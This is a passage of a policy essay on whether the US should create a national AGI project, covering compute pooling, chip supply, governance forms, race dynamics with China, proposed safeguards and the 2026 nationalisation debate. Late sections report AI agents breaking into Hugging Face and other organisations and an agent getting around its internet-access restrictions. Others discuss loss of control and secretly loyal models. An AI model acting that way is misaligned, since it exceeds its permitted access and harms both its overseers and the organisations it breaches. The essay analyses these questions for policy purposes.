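Even these small gains assume that more money would produce more chips, which is doubtful before 2029. ASML now says it cannot meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). It expects to ship about 65 EUV machines in 2026. It had planned capacity for 110 a year by 2028 and may add a dozen or so to that. A new site in Eindhoven will open in 2029 at the earliest. Until then, a government that outbids companies for chips will mostly take them from other buyers.

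Pooling computing still offers a real gain, but its size depends on how much the largest developer already has. Berg and Ho's multiple of four to five implies that the largest developer had 20 to 25 percent of the pool in 2025. A rough check using Epoch AI's figures gives a lower share. Epoch AI put OpenAI's computing at over $15 billion that year, about 15 percent of the $99 billion that Berg and Ho estimate for all AI hardware in the United States. These shares are now more than a year old, so a range is safer than a single figure.

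| Largest developer's share of computing | Increase from pooling | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 6.7 times | 16 months |
| 25 percent | 4 times | 12 months |
| 33 percent | 3 times | 9 to 10 months |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 6 months |

Gaining time by concentrating chips on one training run has become harder. The companies would have to stop serving most of their customers for more than three months, and those customers now include much of the government. If half the chips kept serving customers, the project would lose six months of its gain. Using all the chips for one run would also leave researchers with none for experiments.

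Berg and Ho also assumed three years of purchases, but a project that began in January 2027 would have only one year before the end of 2027. In September 2026 Epoch ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre, at about 0.95 GW, roughly an eighth of the power in Berg and Ho's estimate. A project could divide the training among several sites, though moving data between them would slow it down. A fair estimate is that a project starting now would gain about a year in training compute, nearly all of it from pooling.

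### From computing to capability

A project that is a year ahead in computing is not necessarily a year ahead in what its models can do, because companies also improve their algorithms every year. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and that better methods triple what a given amount of computing can achieve. Together, they make training 12 times as effective each year. A pool that multiplies computing by 4.5 is then ahead by

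ln 4.5 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.6 years

That is about seven months, compared with 13 when only computing counts.

A merged project might find better methods faster. Each frontier developer has techniques it keeps from the others, and a combined team could use the best of each. This gain would come only once, and only if the companies shared what they knew. The penicillin makers promised to cooperate but kept their manufacturing methods to themselves.

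Lead times would limit any growth beyond the initial pool. Epoch AI estimates how long a developer must wait for each kind of expansion:

| What the developer needs | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
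| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing adds roughly a year of delay. On the 2025 trend, one developer would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing by about 2030, but Epoch AI expects these delays to push that to about 2035. It accepts that a determined government could shorten some of the delays. Political pressure can speed up permits, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. Chip factory equipment would be harder to speed up, since most of it comes from ASML and takes 12 to 18 months to arrive.

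Researchers also have to do some experiments in order. They rarely jump straight to a training run hundreds of times larger than the last, because a method that works at one scale may fail at the next. Berg and Ho suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more effort than expected. If a project reached a 500-fold increase in three eightfold steps, and each step took 100 days of training and two months to study the results, the three steps would take 16 months, however many chips the project had. Skipping a step, as the Manhattan Project did when it built Y-12 without a pilot plant, would be risky, because a failed training run at this scale would waste more than three months of nearly all the country's AI computing.

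The project would also need the companies' current staff. Some of them might refuse to join a military programme, given that several thousand Google employees objected to Project Maven. OSRD's scientists joined eagerly during a world war, but a government in peacetime could not count on the same enthusiasm. China's lithography programme pays its recruits very well and keeps some of Huawei's staff on site all week. An American project could match the pay, but many researchers would dislike the isolation and could easily find other work.

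Secrecy might slow the project as well as prompt a few resignations. If each team knows only its own part, as at Huawei, the project loses some of the sharing of ideas that was a reason to merge the companies. The wartime secrecy orders on American patents held back later inventions in a similar way. But frontier developers already keep many methods secret from one another, so a project whose teams shared ideas freely with each other but not with outsiders might lose little.

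Lost competition seems the more serious problem. Several companies now try different approaches and quickly copy whatever works, whereas a single management could choose the wrong approach for everyone. A national AI project could pay for rival teams, as the army did for the atomic bomb, but each team would get only part of the pooled computing. If four teams equally split a pool 4.5 times as large as the leading developer's computing, each would get barely more than that developer already had.

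War over Taiwan is one of the likelier reasons for a government to start a national AI project, but it could also erase the project's gain in speed. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips for AI, and the new capacity is being built nearby. Taiwan bought 32 percent of ASML's chipmaking equipment by value in the third quarter of 2026, South Korea 31 percent and the United States 13 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). If war stopped the supply, the government could still pool the chips already in American data centres. But at fourfold annual growth, one year without new chips could cancel out roughly what pooling had gained, and a replacement factory would take four or five years to build.

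### Whether the route is known

All of this assumes that more resources would bring AGI closer. Levin and Maas argue that money helps only once the main discoveries have been made, and that this applies to AGI as it did to nuclear physics in 1932. They use the term "runway" for the stage at which researchers can list the remaining problems. At that stage, a huge project could finish within a few years.

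"Roadmap to a Roadmap", a 2020 paper, described three possibilities for AGI. The most likely, in its view, was that more basic discoveries were needed first. Alternatively, researchers might already know enough, so that success depended mainly on much larger models and more computing. The third possibility was that the last obstacle would be overcome by a single idea that nobody could plan for and that took few resources to carry out, in which case a national project would add very little.

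Levin and Maas judged which was true by looking at what investors were doing. In 2020, no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each spent over $10 billion a year on research. Levin and Maas reasoned that such companies would have funded a laboratory that could show AGI was within reach. The same test now gives a different answer, because four companies plan to spend $725 billion in a year. But this is only evidence of what investors believe, and they can be wrong. DARPA also thought it had a plan for machine intelligence in 1983, and Levin and Maas count its Strategic Computing Initiative as a sprint that began too early.

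The same spending makes it much harder for a state to far outspend the industry. Levin and Maas pictured a project 10 to 100 times larger than any existing one and beyond the means of private companies. Ten times $725 billion would be nearly a quarter of US GDP. A state could still outspend a single developer tenfold. OpenAI spent about $13 billion on computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and would spend about $29 billion in 2026 at the growth rate Epoch gives. Ten times that would be a slightly larger share of GDP than Apollo's.

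Two AI companies have reported how much AI research their systems can do. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share should be treated with caution. OpenAI said the same month that its system could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. More than half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human help.

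An outside test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. At Oak Ridge, too, Hernandez found that the gains depended on how carefully researchers defined the goal and checked the output.

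Some AI work therefore seems ready for a national project to speed up. Engineers know how to train larger models, and they can hand many well-defined tasks to separate teams or to AI systems. It is much less clear that anyone can list the problems that remain between today's models and AGI, and choosing the right question still depends heavily on people. A national project started now would probably produce larger models sooner, but its funding could not guarantee that those models would be AGI.

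Automated research could make pooling more valuable, because the chips that train models can also run automated researchers. With 4.5 times the computing power, a project could run many more experiments at once. But the companies will have these systems too, so they would also progress faster without a project. If automation doubled the combined yearly improvement from 12-fold to 24-fold, a pool of the same size would put the project less than six months ahead. Pooling would gain more than that only if chips are the main limit on research, and the test by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that judgement is also a limit.

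## Who would control AI under a national project

A government could start a national AI project without owning any models. The project could range from ordinary contracts, which leave most control with the companies, to a single laboratory that the state owns and runs. Published proposals don't specify many of the details, so some entries in this table give the most likely arrangement.

| Form | Who owns the models | Who decides their uses | Who sees the safety evidence |
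|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | The company | The company and the buyer, through the contract | The company, plus any tests the buyer runs |
| Licensing and security rules | The company | The company, within its licence | The company, a regulator and auditors |
| Equity stake | The company, with the state as a shareholder | The managers, unless the state has enough votes | The board, which may include state directors |
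| Public-private partnership | The partners, as their agreement divides them | The state for military uses, the companies for most others | Project staff and cleared officials |
| Allied partnership | Several governments and companies | The members together | Officials from several countries |
| One state-run project | The state | The president and the project's leaders | Project staff and whoever they must report to |

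Under a contract, a company can refuse uses it objects to, although the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how much pressure a government can put on a company that refuses.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a licensing system could grow in steps. Developers would first notify the government before any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, a level that xAI's Grok 3 had passed by early 2025. Later they would have to argue in writing that the run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do, and eventually they might need a regulator's approval. Auditors would check data centres for secret training runs, and the regulator could demand more tests before a model's release. A company that refused to take part would lose the right to gather as many chips as frontier training needs.

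If the government takes equity in AI companies, its control depends largely on whether the shares carry votes. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax of 50 percent on certain AI companies, payable in stock. According to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), a public fund would hold the shares, vote them, take seats on the boards and pay dividends to citizens. Because the companies would hand over the stock, the government would not have to buy it. Even a tenth of Anthropic might cost $150 billion. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 percent, and suggests that small non-voting stakes would be enough. Non-voting shares would give the government part of the profits, but no say over how the models were used and no automatic right to see safety tests.

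Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects something like a partnership. In *IV. The Project*, part of his *Situational Awareness* essays (2024), he imagines the AI companies, the large cloud providers and the government forming a joint venture, whose relationship with the Defense Department would resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The government would keep the military uses for itself. Once the immediate danger had passed, the companies would be free to develop civilian products, as Boeing did when it applied its experience with bombers to the 707 airliner.

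Aschenbrenner would bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies under something like the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent. Belfield also wants an allied partnership, which would start with a pilot project and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. He thinks other countries would see it as more legitimate than a project run by one state or by large technology companies. But the Quebec Agreement is a discouraging model for junior partners, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 soon cut Britain off from most American nuclear information. An ally would be safer from being cut off if it held its own copy of the models or supplied something the United States could not replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines.

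*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines the most centralised form of national project, without recommending or predicting it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act might let the president claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. The government would then have a monopoly without formally nationalising any company. Lawyers disagree about whether the act grants that much power, and a president might need new authority from Congress.

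### The argument for a single project

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because the government would never leave a start-up in charge of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. No such project exists as of November 2026. He also recommends such a project. He admits that the government might run it badly, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

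Aschenbrenner's argument about security concerns a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them and has enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. Outsiders can't check this, but there was other evidence that defences were weak. RAND, a research organisation, ranks AI security in five levels, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Keeping out a foreign state takes more, and Aschenbrenner thinks it would require strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff, secure buildings and help from US intelligence agencies.

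*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts that one project would probably be harder to steal from than several companies. But it would be a more tempting target, so foreign spies would try harder and might start before its defences were ready. Even the Manhattan Project failed to keep Soviet spies out. The government could instead protect several companies, or require all of them to meet a high security standard. Espionage is therefore a good reason for the state to help secure AI companies, but a much weaker reason to merge them.

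Aschenbrenner also worries that competing companies will neglect safety. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. At that point a developer might want to delay its next model for three months to study a warning sign, but fear that a rival would overtake it in that time. A single project would have no domestic rival, and its lead over China would give it time to work on safety. If pooling the country's chips gained about a year of training compute, for example, the project could spend part of that year on tests.

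This assumes that the project's leaders would be willing to give up some of their lead. Forethought argues that a government which had justified the project as a race against China would find it politically hard to slow down. Teams inside the project might also compete with one another. Competition between companies also has some safety benefits, because companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell to customers who may prefer safer products. Regulation could limit the worst effects of that competition while keeping these benefits.

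Aschenbrenner's argument about authority is the hardest to dismiss. If superintelligence is as powerful as he expects, whoever commands it will have power comparable to an army's, and he thinks no chief executive should have that much. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the US government for centuries. He writes that the arrangements AI companies made to restrain themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested". He appears to mean OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

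In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that AI could weaken those restraints. A president who gives soldiers an illegal order needs many people to obey, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems do the soldiers' work, far fewer people are able to refuse. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions. Such principles would be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's wish for models that rarely refuse. A right to use the models for every lawful purpose excludes illegal uses, but somebody still has to recognise an illegal order and stop it.

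### Sabotage and a race with China

A project meant to keep the United States ahead of China could provoke an attack on the project itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival would feel threatened whether the United States lost control of a superintelligence, which would endanger every country, or kept control and could use it to dominate the others. A rival might therefore sabotage the project before it finished, by quietly spoiling a training run with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists because sabotage is relatively easy. They cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

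The threat of sabotage might keep the peace if it deterred every country from making a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to make this deterrence more stable by building data centres far from cities, letting rivals see what happens inside them and stating clearly which actions would bring which response. Letting rivals see inside conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan to keep the project secret from other countries. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, yet weak enough for rival states to watch and interfere. Nobody knows whether this balance is possible. A national project would also make sabotage more attractive by putting much of the country's computing power into a single training run.

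Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a rival would attack, because many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction and a cyberattack might not do enough damage. They also find it hard to imagine China bombing a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. They think the risk would rise sharply if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. They see little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence. Its drive to build chip-making machines shows that it wants to be independent of Western suppliers, a more modest aim. An American project could persuade Beijing that it had to race.

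Katzke and Futerman use game theory to argue that the two countries could avoid this. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. They think superintelligence is instead a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. The table shows their illustrative payoffs, with the American one first. Their own table swaps the payoffs in the cases where only one side races, so this one follows their text.

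| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability, in American eyes, that China will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The United States should hold back if

10p > 1 + p, so p > 1/9

On these numbers, the United States needs only an 11 percent chance that China will hold back for holding back to be its own better choice. If mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, the United States needs to be more than 50 percent sure. If it values winning the race more than mutual restraint, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is the better choice even if it trusts China to hold back.

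The disagreement therefore depends on how dangerous leaders think winning would be. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would overwhelm every army should be very afraid of building it. Such an advantage would require extremely fast progress, leaving little time to learn how to control the system, and a system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. This argument works well against people who share Aschenbrenner's assumptions, though it is weaker against an official who expects AI to bring a large but ordinary military advantage and who might support a national project for that reason alone.

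Katzke and Futerman's own example shows how a government could still choose to race. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, building it looks safer. An agreement could change their minds only by lowering the chance that China builds it, and that depends on inspectors being able to detect a secret project. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could, because a project on this scale would need so much power, equipment and staff.

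### Concentration of power and loss of scrutiny

Forethought worries most about how a single project would affect politics inside the United States. Several AI companies can watch one another and compete to sell their best models to the public. A single project would have less reason to sell its models, so the government might have far better AI than its citizens, courts or opponents. It would also work more closely with the White House than several companies could, since there is only one president. In the worst case, a small group might build a model secretly loyal to them and use it to seize power, and fewer outside experts would be able to notice.

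Because of these dangers, Forethought guesses that centralising would do more harm than good, but stresses that this is very uncertain. Possible remedies include letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and forbidding the project from lobbying, advertising or investing in the media. But a government doesn't need to sell models to survive, as a company does, and could drop such rules whenever they became inconvenient.

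A single project would also leave fewer outsiders to investigate accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and six weeks later the research groups METR and Redwood published their own reports on the incident alongside OpenAI's. If a classified government laboratory had the same accident, the public might learn nothing for years. States can be open about safety, and aviation authorities publish detailed reports on crashes. However, those authorities investigate aircraft that other organisations operate, whereas a government running its own AI project would have to investigate itself.

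### Safeguards

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards for a centralised project:

- Rules on what technical staff must report, with protected ways to raise an alarm or disagree.
- Limits on risk beyond which work must stop.
- A board of technical experts with legal power to block decisions.
- Internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe.
- A division that follows rival countries' progress and prepares for diplomatic crises.
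- A team that develops ways to verify international agreements.
- A plan for how far AI systems may carry out AI research themselves.

Technical staff would have to report every quarter, each time the model showed a capability on a fixed list, and each time training compute grew by a set multiple. The choice of multiple makes a large difference. Hastings-Woodhouse found that OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold one. If a project increased its compute 500-fold, OpenAI's rule would require about nine rounds of tests, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's three.

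She suggests modelling a system for urgent warnings on CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to carry intelligence alerts to the president. CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year. Staff with safety concerns could also use a formal dissent channel, which would have to reach a decision on each complaint. A representative would argue their case so that they could stay anonymous. The Manhattan Project had no such channel for Szilard's petition.

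The strongest of these safeguards would be a board that could block the next training run, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give it that power by law. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials, noting that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. Both ideas would involve people from outside the project, and would work best early on, while the board still had more power than the people it supervised. Forethought doubts that any written rule could restrain a project that had become powerful enough to ignore it, and none of the seven safeguards fully resolves that doubt.

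### The nationalisation debate of 2026

Politicians in both parties supported public ownership of AI companies in 2026. Dolan reports in *Automatic for the people?* that after Sanders set out his plan, Trump said he liked the idea of "a partnership with the American public". The news site NOTUS had just reported that senior officials were holding early talks with Altman and others about companies voluntarily giving up shares. Dolan notes that the government's Intel stake had grown fivefold in value, to about $50 billion. That gain helps to explain the appeal of public ownership, but a rising share price doesn't measure how safe a company's products are.

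Some writers want the state to take control rather than a share of the profits. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that society cannot leave in the hands of oligarchs. InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026) summarises a more limited proposal from Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's article in The Guardian. They would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if investors decided that the companies could not make money. Models are expensive to train and soon out of date, and free Chinese models may be only a few months behind. Schneier and Sanders think the laboratories would be valuable to the public even if the business failed. Such a rescue would probably cost much less than buying the companies at current prices, but it would give the state control only after a crash.

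Opponents of state control dispute that government ownership would serve the public better. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major communications technology has prompted calls for the government to manage or own it in the name of safety, jobs or shared wealth. The pattern is old, but that alone doesn't make the present worries wrong. Nuclear weapons prompted the same demand, and few people now regret that private companies cannot own them. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) attacks Republicans for calling Democrats socialists while giving the government stakes in private companies.

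During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Altman said it might be better if AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, warned that an industry would be nationalised if it took people's office jobs and refused to help the military.

Kalash thinks nationalisation has already begun, through equity stakes, public contracts, export controls and vetoes on security grounds. He thinks this could benefit the companies too, because many people distrust unelected executives with systems that could reshape work, schools and courts, and a small public stake might make the companies look more legitimate. But the distrust is about who makes the decisions, and a non-voting stake would leave the same executives making them. It could even weaken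 oversight, because a government that collects dividends from AI companies loses money when it delays a profitable model. Its interests as a shareholder would then conflict with its role as a regulator.

### Whether the state could slow AI down

State involvement could slow AI development, on purpose or by accident. A centralised project might become bureaucratic and try fewer ideas, and China might respond by blockading Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of chips. Licensing would add some delay, but Belfield expects it to be small because only a few companies train frontier models, they do it once or twice a year, and they already assess the risks while planning.

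In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their own work before any government made them. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, announced on 31 August that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on its internet access. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, and Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

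These pauses weaken Aschenbrenner's claim that competing companies will race ahead. OpenAI gave up time and revenue while its rivals were still working. But both companies paused only after their systems had done something alarming, and each decided for itself when it was safe to resume. A pause of a few weeks is also much easier for a company to accept than the months or years that a serious problem with a superintelligence might require.

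On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to having such evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed the industry should pace itself and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". A few days later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

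An agreement on the pace of AI development would probably need relief from competition law. The Trump administration gave munitions makers such relief in June, but its aim was to increase output. Trump showed no interest in slowing AI. Rendall and colleagues quote him saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cite a report that he thought a smart president was the only restraint AI needed. Two weeks later he signed the White House accord, which does not limit the pace of development. The British government's September update on AI listed no bill on frontier models. A week later, a parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive AI law. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks.

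Centralising AI development in a national project would make its pace depend much more on who was in power. Under this president, the project's leaders would probably have been less willing to pause than OpenAI and Anthropic were. A different government could use the same project to stop all frontier training in the country at once, which no single company can do.

Barnett and Scher want governments to build the means to halt frontier AI worldwide before they need it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They consider a US national project highly dangerous in three ways: it could lose control of its AI, start a war or entrench a bad government. They rate today's light regulation as less likely to start a war or entrench a bad government, but more likely to let terrorists misuse AI. These ratings are their own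 judgements.

A worldwide halt would depend on monitoring large collections of chips, which would get harder every year. If better methods cut the computing needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 4×10²³ after five years. Belfield wants the licensing threshold to rise over time, so that it affects only the largest developers. Under a halt, the threshold would have to fall, so inspectors would have to watch many more computers and their owners.
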